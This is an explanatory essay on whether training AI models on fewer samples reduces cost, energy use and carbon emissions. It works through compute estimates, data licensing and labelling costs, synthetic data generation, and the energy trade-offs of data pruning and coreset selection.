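# Data efficiency and the cost, energy use and carbon footprint of training AI models

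## The argument and the quantities it relies on

A machine learning system is more data-efficient if it needs fewer distinct samples to reach a given performance. For example, a program that learns to recognise cats from a thousand labelled photographs is more data-efficient than one that needs a million to do equally well. Papers on reinforcement learning mostly call this "sample efficiency". The most obvious reason to want data efficiency is that some data are scarce, and some are slow or dangerous to collect. Many papers also argue that a system that needs fewer samples is cheaper to train and uses less electricity, and so emits less carbon dioxide.

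Training a model on fewer samples can reduce cost, energy use and carbon emissions, but this depends on how researchers reduced the number of samples. One common way is to do more arithmetic on each sample, which can offset the savings. Telling these cases apart requires a few quantities.

### Samples, parameters and epochs

A machine-learning model is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means showing the model a sample, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce that error. What counts as one sample depends on the kind of learning. For an image classifier, it is a labelled image. For a language model, it is a token (a piece of text, often part of a word) that the model has to predict from the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, it is one step in an environment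 such as a video game or a simulated robot. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, for instance on mathematics problems with known answers. They call one complete attempt at a task, such as one written solution, a rollout.

A model can learn from the same sample many times. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. ImageNet-1K, a standard dataset for training image classifiers, has 1.28 million training images. In *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI*, Wilson, Millard and colleagues (2026) take 300 epochs as a representative recipe for training on it. A model trained that way processes 384 million images, of which only 1.28 million are distinct. The comparable quantity in reinforcement learning is the updates-to-data ratio, which is the number of learning updates the program makes for each new step in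 the environment. A program with a high ratio reuses its stored experience many times before it collects more.

Data efficiency concerns the number of distinct samples, but the electricity bill depends on the number of samples processed, including repeats. The two are easy to confuse because the word "data" covers both.

### From tokens to kilograms of CO2

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Engineers count it in FLOPs, short for floating-point operations, and compute efficiency is how little compute a learner needs to reach a given performance. For language models there is a rule of thumb:

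training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) explains the factor of 6. In the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, or two operations. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, takes about twice as many operations, or four. A token used in two epochs counts twice.

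The rule is rough, though *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes it as the common approximation. It omits the computation needed to compare each token with the others in the same passage, which is small unless the passages are very long relative to the model's size. Researchers also disagree about whether to count the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into lists of numbers. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that ignoring them skews the estimates for small models.

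Under the rule, training a small language model with 600 million parameters on 12 billion tokens, each read once, takes 6 × 600 million × 12 billion, or about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. A January 2026 run in the log of nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open-source project for training small language models, used almost the same amount, 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. It took 3.04 hours on eight H100s, Nvidia chips (GPUs) that many AI developers train on. The resulting model beat the benchmark score of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and the run cost about $73, according to a note by Karpathy that Willison (2026) reproduced.

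*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that an H100 at full load draws about 600 watts, so eight of them use 8 × 0.6 × 3.04 = 14.6 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in 3.04 hours. Morrison and colleagues multiply this by 1.74 to include the power used by the rest of the servers and the network. The building also uses electricity, mostly for cooling. Data-centre operators express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of all the electricity a data centre uses to the electricity its computers use. The Texas data centre where Morrison and colleagues worked had a PUE of 1.2. The total is therefore 14.6 × 1.74 × 1.2, or about 30 kWh, roughly what an American household uses in a day.

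The last conversion uses the carbon intensity of the electricity, which is the grams of CO2 equivalent emitted per kilowatt-hour. CO2 equivalent includes other greenhouse gases, weighted by their warming effect. At the Texas site's 332 grams, the run emits about 10 kilograms. At the world average, it would emit 13 or 14 kilograms, depending on the estimate. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts that average at 435 grams for 2025, counting only CO2. The research group Ember puts it at 458 grams of CO2 equivalent, as reported in Down To Earth's *Clean energy meets entire global demand growth as renewables overtake coal*.

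These are all operational emissions, which come from running the hardware. Embodied emissions come from making and disposing of it. Morrison and colleagues estimate manufacturing emissions at 13 grams per GPU-hour, which adds about 0.3 kilograms here, but they call the figure a rough approximation because chip makers do not publish the data.

The main training stage of Olmo 3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, used about 1,423 megawatt-hours (MWh), some 47,000 times the small run's 30 kilowatt-hours. If energy use grows in proportion to FLOPs, the small run's figure can be scaled up to estimate the energy use of larger runs. Measurements in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) allow a check, because they include the power draw of H100s during the training of earlier Olmo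 models. They exclude the rest of the server, so the comparison has to leave out the factor of 1.74.

| Model | Tokens processed | Energy scaled up from the small run | Energy from measured GPU power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 3 trillion | about 7 MWh | 30 MWh |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 trillion | about 68 MWh | 157 MWh |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5.6 trillion | about 165 MWh | 230 MWh |

FLOPs predict energy use only roughly. The estimates are too low by a factor of 1.4 to 4, even on the same kind of chip. The most likely reason is that the small run kept its chips busier, since chips still draw power while waiting for data or for other chips.

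### The argument in five steps

With these quantities in hand, the environmental case for data efficiency comes apart into five claims.

1. Fewer samples cost less to acquire. Somebody has to write, photograph, label, license or simulate each of them.
2. Fewer samples need less compute.
3. Less compute uses less energy.
4. Less energy emits less carbon.
5. Savings on each run lower the total, for a developer or for the whole field.

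Step 1 does not depend on the others. A hospital with two hundred scans of a rare disease cares about it regardless of the electricity bill. Steps 2, 3 and 4 are a series of multiplications, as in the worked example, so later steps do not recover a saving lost at step 2. Step 5 concerns what people do with the money and machine time they save. Economists call the part of an expected saving that is lost to increased use the rebound effect. In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) suspect a rebound effect in the training of AI models.

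### Where the argument came from

The argument is usually traced to two papers from the summer of 2019. In one of them, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated the energy use and carbon emissions of training several language-processing models of the day. They ran models for up to a day each, logged the processors' power draw, and multiplied it by the training times that the models' developers had reported. They then applied a PUE of 1.58, the world average for data centres in 2018, and converted the energy to emissions at the American average of 0.954 pounds (433 grams) of CO2 per kWh. They estimated that training BERT, a Google model with 110 million parameters, used 1,507 kWh and emitted about 650 kilograms of CO2. That is fifty times the energy of the nanochat run, even though BERT is the smaller model, which gives an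 idea of how dated the 2019 figures are.

The paper's best-known estimate is that a neural architecture search, an automated search through many possible model designs, emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide equivalent, about five times the lifetime emissions of a car, including its fuel. Strubell and colleagues extrapolated this figure from the number of training steps in another team's paper and an assumed set of GPUs, rather than measuring it.

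The number of samples plays almost no part in these figures, which is odd given how the argument developed. The large figures came from repeated training. Strubell and colleagues examined the logs of one of their own projects, where training the final model once emitted 39 pounds of CO2. The whole project took 4,789 training jobs over 172 days and emitted 78,468 pounds, about two thousand times as much. They recommended reporting training times and sensitivity to settings, giving academics fairer access to hardware, and putting effort into computationally efficient hardware and algorithms, but they did not recommend improving data efficiency.

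It enters with Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, who wanted researchers to report what a result had cost alongside how accurate it was. They wrote the cost of a result R as

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

where E is the cost of processing one example, D the size of the training dataset, and H the number of experiments with different hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training starts. Each factor had been growing. BERT's larger version had trained on 3 billion pieces of words and its successor XLNet on 32 billion, and one Google team had trained 12,800 networks in a single architecture search. Schwartz and colleagues suggested that papers plot accuracy against the size of the training set, as a baseline for more data-efficient research.

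This equation is step 2 in algebraic form. Cost is proportional to D, so halving the dataset halves the cost. For a language model, E × D is the same product as in the rule of thumb, with 6 × parameters as the compute per token. But D is the size of the dataset, and compute depends on the number of samples processed. Halving D therefore halves the compute only if the model goes through the data once, or if the number of epochs stays fixed when the dataset shrinks. Schwartz and colleagues called the equation a simplification and noted that it ignores the number of epochs. E and H have to stay fixed as well. H matters because experiments and failed runs can use most of the compute, as in the development of Olmo 3, where they made up 82% of the GPU-hours.

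They also advised researchers to count operations rather than carbon. The carbon from a given computation depends on the local electricity supply, so two laboratories with different supplies would report different numbers for identical code. They preferred to compare methods at step 2, because steps 3 and 4 depend on the circumstances of whoever runs the code.

### How researchers make the argument today

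In reinforcement learning, the argument usually starts from how wasteful the learning is. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) give two examples in their survey, *Causal Reinforcement Learning*. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, trained on about 30 million games against itself, and OpenAI's robot hand for solving a Rubik's Cube needed nearly ten thousand years of simulated experience. The survey takes step 2 without arguing for it, moving directly from the number of samples to "a high training cost", and calls for algorithms that save time and computational resources.

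In *Adaptive Data Exploitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to carbon emissions. Their impact statement, the short passage on consequences for society that machine-learning conferences ask for, discusses the electricity that AI training consumes and the resulting emissions. It presents their method, ADEPT, as a data-efficient and computation-efficient method "with the potential to reduce energy consumption and carbon emissions".

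Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm that ADEPT builds on, collects a batch of experience, learns from it for three epochs, then discards it and collects another. ADEPT saves compute by varying the number of epochs between one and three during training. Its simplest version, which rotates through the three options, used 70% as much compute as PPO on Procgen, a set of sixteen video games, and its scores were close to PPO's or better.

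Simple arithmetic reproduces that figure. Choosing an action takes one forward pass per step. Learning from the step takes a forward and a backward pass in every epoch, which together use as much compute as three forward passes. The total compute per step is therefore equivalent to 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 forward passes with three epochs, or 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 with an average of two.

Every Procgen run, with or without ADEPT, used 25 million steps in the environment, so the number of samples does not appear in the calculation. The 30% reduction in compute came from doing less with each sample, not from needing fewer samples. Yuan and colleagues do have evidence of data efficiency, since some scores were higher after the same number of steps, and on a set of small maze-like tasks ADEPT needed fewer steps to succeed. The method may well improve both compute and data efficiency. But the evaluation did not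 go beyond FLOPs and scores, so steps 3 and 4 remain presumptions.

### Four ways to need fewer samples

Step 2 holds for some ways of saving samples but not others. The worked example, a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion training tokens, shows how much the outcomes can differ.

| Training run | Distinct tokens | Epochs | Parameters | Compute (FLOPs) | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
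| Original run | 12 billion | 1 | 600 million | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 30 kWh |
| Half the text | 6 billion | 1 | 600 million | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ | 15 kWh |
| A tenth of the text, read ten times | 1.2 billion | 10 | 600 million | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 30 kWh |
| The same tenth, with a model twice the size | 1.2 billion | 10 | 1.2 billion | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ | 61 kWh |

These rows are calculations rather than experimental results, and the four models might not perform equally well. If they did, the two runs on a tenth of the text would be by far the most data-efficient, but one would save no energy and the other would use twice as much as the original run.

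The argument best fits selecting better samples. Data pruning means leaving out training samples judged redundant or harmful. If the model and the number of epochs stay the same, training compute falls in proportion to the number of samples, though the selection itself also uses compute. Wilson and colleagues have this kind of saving in mind when they urge the field to practise "data frugality" and not just preach it. Choosing a better dataset can have a similar effect. On the nanochat leaderboard, where people compete to match GPT-2's score in the least time, the record fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02 in March 2026, and the only change listed was a switch of dataset.

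More epochs, a larger model or a higher updates-to-data ratio can all help a learner get more from the same samples, but they also raise the compute per distinct sample. Total compute rises if compute per sample grows by a larger factor than the number of samples shrinks. If the learner needs half the samples but does ten times the work on each, compute goes up fivefold. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge in the introduction to the paper with the climate statement that techniques for data efficiency often bring in auxiliary models and objectives that add considerably to the computation. Their examples include data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the same observations.

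A better learning algorithm learns more from each sample with about the same arithmetic, so step 2 holds. But it can be hard to tell such an algorithm from one that has moved computation elsewhere. Deng and colleagues describe a method for robots that identifies which features of a situation affect the outcome, so that the learner can ignore the rest. It does this by changing one feature at a time in a model of the environment and observing the result. This simplifies the learner's problem, but the trials also take computation, which a count of training samples alone could leave out.

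The remaining way is to reuse a model that somebody has already trained. A developer can adjust an existing model with a modest number of new samples (fine-tuning), or train a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one (distillation). Deng and colleagues include such methods in their survey, but say that training elsewhere first improves sample efficiency on the new task "indirectly". The developer's own run can use very little compute, but the original run used much more, and whether compute has fallen depends on how much of the original run is counted towards the new project. If a thousand projects start from the same model, each one's share is small, and together they have probably avoided a great deal of repeated training. If a laboratory trains a large model only to teach a single small one, all the compute counts towards that project, however few samples the small model needed.

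## What training data costs to acquire, in money and in carbon

Step 1 of the argument, that fewer samples cost less to acquire, holds only for samples that developers pay for. They can download billions of web pages for free, but they pay by the hour for a specialist who writes model answers or a robot that practises grasping. Ranking types of data by carbon emissions gives a different order from ranking them by price.

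### Crawled and licensed text

Language models learn mostly from crawled text, which software collects by following links between web pages and saving their contents. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has collected such text since 2008 and gives it away. Amazon hosts the archive under a sponsorship programme, so downloads are also free. By Common Crawl's own count, 64% of large language models have trained on its data. Because the text is already free, a developer who needs half as much of it saves only some storage and processing.

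Publishers charge AI companies for the use of their content. The Wall Street Journal valued News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI at more than $250 million over five years, and reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. Few publishers can expect such sums. In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many, calls the News Corp deal an exception that the rest of the industry misreads. Publishers are still signing new deals, however. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial agreement (Tobitt, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, 2026), and Condé Nast signed a multi-year licence with Meta (Davies, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, 2026).

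If a licence is a flat fee for an archive, training on half the archive saves no money. The developer saves only if it needs so little text that it can skip the deal altogether. Even that saving may not last, because these contracts are less and less about training, as Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 of them, explains in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Chatbots now summarise publishers' articles in their answers, and some publishers are paid for this. A model trained on a tenth of the text would still need access to current news to answer questions about it.

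In July 2026 a US federal judge approved a settlement in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pays $1.5 billion for more than 482,000 books, or about $3,100 each. AP (2026) reported that authors and publishers have claimed 91% of the books. *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026) found that some authors consider the payment small. The payment is not a fee for training, because an earlier ruling in the same case held that training on copyrighted books was not illegal and that Anthropic had done wrong by taking millions of them from pirate websites. Needing fewer books would have saved Anthropic money only because it would have pirated fewer.

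That ruling does not settle every case. In November 2026 publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for a decision in their case against OpenAI, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The question is whether training counts as fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. If OpenAI wins, developers will have less reason to pay for training text, and will save less money by needing less of it.

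### What the text would cost to write

The price developers pay for text is a poor measure of the work that went into it. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute, an ordinary typing speed that leaves no time for thought, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That comes to about $2.14 per thousand words for any kind of text. At that rate, a 70,000-word novel would cost $150 and the Encyclopaedia Britannica would cost $85,560, but the encyclopaedia's 15th edition actually cost $32 million before printing.

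By these estimates, the text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training for most models, 300 times as much for GPT-4, and 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. The training costs include hardware, energy and, for some models, staff. For three of ten companies that had recently trained large models, the text would have cost more than a year's revenue.

The rule of thumb for compute shows what drives the ratio. If the model reads each token once, the number of tokens cancels out:

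cost of text ÷ cost of compute = price per token ÷ (6 × parameters × price per FLOP)

Training a 600-million-parameter model costs about $6 per billion tokens at the price of the $73 nanochat run. Writing a billion tokens at Kandpal and Raffel's rate costs about $1.6 million, if a token averages three-quarters of a word. A model a hundred times larger costs a hundred times more to train per token, so its ratio of writing cost to training cost is a hundred times lower. A very high ratio can therefore result from cheap training as well as from a large amount of text.

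Kandpal and Raffel themselves raise the main objection, that learning from a text doesn't mean owing its writer for the cost of writing it. Their example is a software engineer who reads a free blog post about a programming language, makes the employer's product much faster and gets a promotion. Nobody thinks the engineer owes the blogger a share of the raise. Kandpal and Raffel still hold that companies building commercial products on other people's writing should pay for it.

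The objection concerns who deserves payment and doesn't affect the arithmetic. A more practical problem is that Kandpal and Raffel calculate the cost of replacing text that developers don't have to replace. People have already written the web, mostly for other reasons, and another copy costs almost nothing. The same novel could cost a developer $15 in a bookshop, $150 at Kandpal and Raffel's rate, or $3,100 under the Anthropic settlement. Their estimate is good evidence of how much human work language models depend on, but poor evidence of what a developer would save by using less text, which is close to zero for crawled pages.

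### Experts, environments and robots

Using fewer samples does save money when people make them to order. Pay for labelling and similar work ranged from about $1 to $50 an hour in 2023, according to estimates that Kandpal and Raffel cite. At the top rate, ten thousand example answers that each take an hour to write cost $500,000. If each answer is 500 tokens long, that is ten cents a token, about sixty times the rate for typing. Developers buy a lot of this work. Reuters reported in 2025 that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024. Halving the number of answers roughly halves the bill, so step 1 holds almost exactly here.

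Custom environments for reinforcement learning are expensive, and most of the cost is in building them. An environment might be a working imitation of an online shop, with tasks to complete and a program that checks the result. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Once an environment is built, a model can attempt its tasks thousands or millions of times, and each further attempt adds only the cost of computation. A learner that needs fewer steps in the same environment therefore saves on compute (step 2), but it saves on acquisition only if it can learn from fewer environments.

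Collecting data with a physical robot is expensive because every step takes real time, wears out the machine and often needs a person nearby. OpenAI's robot hand needed nearly ten thousand years of simulated experience, or about 88 million hours. Collecting that on real hardware, with one attendant per robot, would cost about $340 million in wages alone, even at Kandpal and Raffel's $3.85 an hour. If each robot and its computer drew only 100 watts, they would use 8.8 gigawatt-hours and emit about 3,900 tonnes of CO2 equivalent at the world average carbon intensity. OpenAI used a simulator because collecting so much data on real robots would be impractical. But these estimates show that when each sample needs a machine running in real time, acquiring data can account for most of both the money spent and the carbon emitted.

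### The carbon footprint of crawling and processing

The carbon footprint of crawled text is small. Tailpipe, which measures the emissions of cloud computing, worked with Common Crawl on its usage data for March 2025 and calculated emissions of 326.4 kilograms of CO2 equivalent for the month. That is roughly 820 kWh of electricity at the 390 grams per kilowatt-hour that Tailpipe used. Storage accounted for just over half of the emissions. The three phases of the crawl produced about 267 kilograms, and the rest came from servers that were already running in the days before it began.

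*March 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Vaughan, 2025) reports that the crawl contains 2.74 billion pages, not the five billion that Tailpipe gives and Wilson and colleagues repeat. The emissions per page are therefore about 0.12 milligrams, nearly twice what the five billion figure implies but still very little. Developers also use more than one crawl. A hundred crawls at the March 2025 rate would emit 33 tonnes, about 7% of the emissions from the main training stage of Olmo 3 32B, and that total is divided among all the developers who use the archive.

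The estimate covers only Common Crawl's own use of Amazon's servers. It leaves out the electricity used by the websites that answered the requests, the network in between, and companies that run their own crawlers. It also leaves out everything after the download, when developers remove duplicates, filter out junk and store their own copies. Developers rarely count this later work. In an example from Wilson and colleagues, the researchers who built a 3-trillion-token corpus reported which computers they had used to clean it, but did not convert that into energy or carbon.

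BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters from the international BigScience project, is a partial exception. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, attribute 3.3 of the project's 66.29 tonnes of emissions to "miscellaneous processes such as benchmarking, data processing and tokenization". This is the source of the 5% figure that people quote for data work.

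The 5% is a share of the whole project, which included several smaller models. The same work equals 13% of the final BLOOM run alone. The estimate is too high in that it includes benchmarking, which is not data work. But it may also be too low, because Luccioni and colleagues calculated the project's energy use from GPU-hours, and much of the filtering of text runs on ordinary processors. It is therefore only a rough indication that data work was a minor part of the total.

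Finding data takes more energy when the search uses a neural network. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a project on machine translation for 200 languages, mined large collections of text for pairs of sentences that are translations of each other. The mining took 108,366 GPU-hours and emitted 17.55 tonnes, as much as Common Crawl would emit in 54 months at its March 2025 rate.

### Text generated by other models

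Data acquisition can account for a substantial share of the carbon footprint, most clearly when the data is synthetic text that developers generate with an existing model. Generating a token takes a forward pass, which uses a third of the compute needed to train a model of the same size on that token. If the generating model is more than three times the size of the new model, generating the text takes more compute than training the new model on it once. Generating text that the developer later discards takes additional compute.

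| Project | Energy for the data work | Energy for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (processing, including benchmarking) | 58 MWh | 433 MWh for the final training run |
| Olmo 3 (synthetic data) | about 2,030 MWh | 1,947 MWh for the final training runs |
| Tucano 2 (synthetic text) | 14.4 MWh | 6.5 MWh for everything else tracked |
| DocDjinn (synthetic documents) | 0.11 MWh | 0.75 MWh for training |

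Morrison and colleagues estimate that data generation for Olmo 3 produced 675 tonnes of emissions, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all the final training runs together and 16% of the project's total of 4,251 tonnes. The generated data was used only in the later stages of training, after the model had learned from ordinary text. They based the estimate on GPU-hours, assuming 200 watts per processor and the overheads and carbon intensity of the Texas data centre, although the work ran on Frontier, a supercomputer elsewhere. Some of the energy was used to filter out reinforcement learning problems that the model already solved too often.

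*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), on a family of Portuguese language models, reports energy use that software tracked as the work ran. Generating the synthetic text took 14,400 of the 20,856 kWh tracked, or 69%. Training the project's own 600-million-parameter model took 873 kWh, about one-sixteenth as much. The tracking left out cooling and some of the data processing, so the real totals are higher.

Training can also use more energy than generating the data. *DocDjinn* (2026), which describes a system for producing synthetic documents, reports about 113 kWh for generating 533 million tokens and 752 kWh for training. The generation figure is a guess based on similar models, because the developers used Claude through Anthropic's servers and could not measure its energy use. At that rate, generating the 12 billion tokens of the worked example would take about 2,500 kWh, compared with 30 kWh to train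 on them. Reuse lowers the generation energy per team, since a synthetic dataset that fifty teams train on needs generating only once.

### When saving money costs carbon

Apart from robot data and synthetic text, producing expensive kinds of data causes few emissions relative to their price. Suppose specialists spend 10,000 hours writing ten thousand answers, at a cost of $500,000, and each uses a 30-watt laptop. The laptops would use 300 kWh, which at the Texas carbon intensity emits about 100 kilograms of CO2 equivalent. Spending the same money on GPU time at the nanochat price would emit about 68 tonnes, nearly seven hundred times as much, though counting the specialists' heating and commuting would narrow the gap. Needing fewer expert answers therefore saves money but does little to cut emissions.

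Expensive data can even increase emissions. Kandpal and Raffel call for research on "price-optimal" models, whose developers would divide a fixed budget between buying text and training on it. In the worked example, training a model twice the size on a tenth of the text, repeated ten times, used 61 kWh, compared with 30 kWh for the original run. If both models performed equally well and the developer paid Kandpal and Raffel's rate for text, buying less of it would save about $17 million, while the extra GPU time would cost about $73. A developer would probably accept that trade, even though it would double the emissions from training.

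## Training on a selected part of the data

Data pruning supports step 2 of the argument, that training on fewer samples takes less compute, most strongly. But the model may be less accurate, and choosing which samples to leave out also takes compute, sometimes more than the pruning saves.

### How selection works

Most methods score every sample, keep the share with the best scores and train a new model on it. They differ mainly in which score they use.

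Some scores measure difficulty. To calculate forgetting scores, a developer trains a model on the full dataset and counts how often it classifies each image correctly and later gets it wrong. An image that the model learns early and never forgets is probably redundant. EL2N, which is quicker to calculate, uses the size of the model's errors early in training. Other scores measure uncertainty. Dyn-Unc, for example, combines the uncertainty of a model's predictions with the way they change during training. For text, a common score is perplexity, which is high when an existing language model predicts a document badly. Developers can also ask a language model whether a document is worth training on.

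Training on only the hardest samples can give much lower accuracy than training on a random subset. Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. A model trained on the hardest 5% of images, those with the highest EL2N scores, reached 15% accuracy, while training on the worst of 30 random subsets of the same size gave 56%. The hardest images tend to be unusual for their class, and a model learns little about ordinary images from a few unusual ones.

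Deduplication removes copies. A program can look for documents that share long runs of words, or it can convert each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and look for lists that are nearly the same.

A coreset, in the strict sense, is a subset with a mathematical guarantee. Training looks for the parameters θ that make the total error over all samples small. A coreset keeps a few samples and gives each a weight w, so that

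sum of error(θ) over all samples ≈ sum of w × error(θ) over the kept samples

If ten images are nearly identical, one of them with a weight of 10 can represent all ten. When the weighted sum of losses over the subset stays close to the sum over the full dataset for all model parameters θ, minimising the subset's sum nearly minimises the full one. Many papers call any selected subset a coreset, whether or not it comes with this guarantee.

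In active learning, a model trained on a few labelled samples selects the unlabelled samples with the most uncertain predictions, and people label those. The model then trains again and the cycle repeats. The main purpose is to save on labelling, which belongs to step 1, but some researchers also propose active learning as a way to cut emissions.

### ImageNet with a quarter of the images removed

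Wilson and colleagues make the fullest case that pruning saves energy. They first estimated how much energy researchers had used to train models on ImageNet-1K. They had a language model read the papers accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, to find the share that trained a model on the dataset from scratch. They applied that share to all publications that mention ImageNet and counted one run per paper, which gave an estimate of 46,179 training runs between 2017 and 2025.

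Training ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on one Nvidia A100 GPU used 0.394 kWh per epoch, or 118 kWh for 300 epochs. All the runs together would have used 5.46 gigawatt-hours (GWh), nearly four times the energy of the main training stage of Olmo 3 32B, and emitted about 2,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent at the world average carbon intensity. Storing one copy of the dataset per run for a year would add 0.36 GWh.

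The stated margin of 2.5% covers only mistakes in classifying papers, so the number of runs is less certain than that. The method that Wilson and colleagues describe requires the share of ImageNet-mentioning conference papers that trained on the dataset, which was 25% to 37%. Their tables show that they instead used the share of all conference papers that did, 9% to 14%, and matched the years in reverse order. Redoing the calculation from the same tables gives about 115,000 runs and 13.6 GWh. That total assumes 300 epochs per run, which is long. At the 90 epochs that Liu and Han use for ImageNet, it would be 4.1 GWh. So 5 GWh is about the right order of magnitude for one run per paper, though many papers will have needed more than one.

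To estimate how much pruning could have saved, Wilson and colleagues took published accuracy results from He and colleagues, who introduced Dyn-Unc in 2024, and Tan and colleagues, who introduced InfoMax in 2025. Both methods could remove 25% of the images with no loss of accuracy. Wilson and colleagues then measured energy use themselves, on the full dataset and on a version with 25% of the images removed.

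| Model | kWh per epoch, all images | kWh per epoch, 25% removed | Energy saved | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 0.280 | 0.199 | 29% | 32% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.394 | 0.265 | 33% | 40% |
| Swin-T | 0.700 | 0.530 | 24% | 24% |

Two of the savings are larger than a quarter, so something besides the amount of arithmetic must have changed, perhaps the time the GPU spent waiting for images to load. Wilson and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure energy use rather than infer it from the size of the dataset.

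The energy measurements come from training runs that removed images at random, while the accuracy results come from other researchers' experiments with carefully selected subsets. Combining them is reasonable because an image should take about the same energy to process however it was chosen. But the combination leaves out the energy used for selection, and neither set of experiments shows a model reaching full accuracy with less total energy.

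*A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025), a survey of the field, lists smaller carbon footprints among the benefits of coresets. But when Wilson and colleagues sampled ten papers on coreset methods, three gave energy efficiency as a motive and only one measured it.

Some direct measurements exist for small problems. In *Data-Centric Green AI* (2022), Verdecchia, Cruz and colleagues trained six classical algorithms to detect spam in a set of 5,574 text messages. Using fewer messages cut energy use by up to 92%, with some loss of accuracy. They picked the messages at random within each class, so selection took almost no computation. The result is only weak evidence about large neural networks.

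### When selection pays for itself

Suppose selection uses energy S once, a training run on the full dataset uses E, and each run on the selected part saves a fraction s of that. After n runs the savings come to n × s × E. They exceed the cost of selection when

n > S ÷ (s × E)

Some methods, including Dyn-Unc, may need a full training run on the whole dataset to calculate the scores. In that case, S = E and the formula reduces to 1 ÷ s. With the measured savings, selection breaks even after 3.0 runs for ResNet-50, 3.4 for ResNet-34 and 4.2 for Swin-T. Wilson and colleagues give this as three to four runs.

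The computation needed to select the data is negligible for a dataset as popular as ImageNet. Wilson and colleagues estimate that publishing a pruned version at the start would have saved 1.4 to 1.9 GWh. For a company that trains one model on its own data, the same method would take 75% more computation than training on the full dataset, because the company would need one full run to select the data and three-quarters of another to train on it.

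Scoring takes much less compute if a suitable model already exists, because it then needs only one forward pass per image. Training for 300 epochs takes as much compute as 900 forward passes per image, so S is about 0.1% of E. Otherwise, most of the scoring compute goes into training the scoring model. *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025) gives an ImageNet example for a method called D² pruning, in which training the scoring model takes 6.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs and training the final model on the selected images takes 2.8 × 10¹⁷.

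The formula also assumes that the alternative to pruning is a full-length run. But a developer who wants to save a quarter of the compute can keep all the images and train for 225 epochs instead of 300. Liu and Han compared pruning with simple strategies like this one. They timed selection and training on the same machine and measured which strategy gave the most accurate model within a given time. They tested eight time limits on each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. In all sixteen cases, the most accurate model came from training on a random subset, a fresh random subset in each epoch, or the full dataset for fewer epochs.

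On ImageNet, with about 18 GPU-hours, training on all the images for fewer epochs reached 66.2% accuracy, and training on a random subset with balanced classes reached 65.8%. Herding, which picks images whose average matches that of their class, reached 64.1%. Its selection step took 5.45 hours before training began. Keeping fewer images would hardly have shortened that step, because 95% to 99% of selection time is spent scanning the full dataset, whatever share the developer keeps.

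These results considerably weaken the case for pruning in one-off projects, but they aren't conclusive, because Liu and Han tested neither Dyn-Unc nor InfoMax and measured time, not energy. Still, the comparison with a shorter run is fair, and people who claim that pruning doesn't reduce accuracy usually leave it out.

### Choosing text with a language model

Language models are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times, so scoring takes up a larger share of the total compute. Scoring needs only forward passes, so if the scoring model is as large as the model being trained, scoring takes a third of the compute of a single-epoch training run on the same text.

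Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues introduced Ask-LLM, a method for selecting training data, in *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (2024). It shows an existing language model each document, asks whether the document contains useful information for training, and uses the probability of the answer "yes" as the document's score. They applied it to C4, a cleaned collection of 184 billion tokens from Common Crawl, and trained T5 models with 60 million and 800 million parameters on the selected text. These models did better than models trained on all of C4, even when Ask-LLM had rejected 90% of it.

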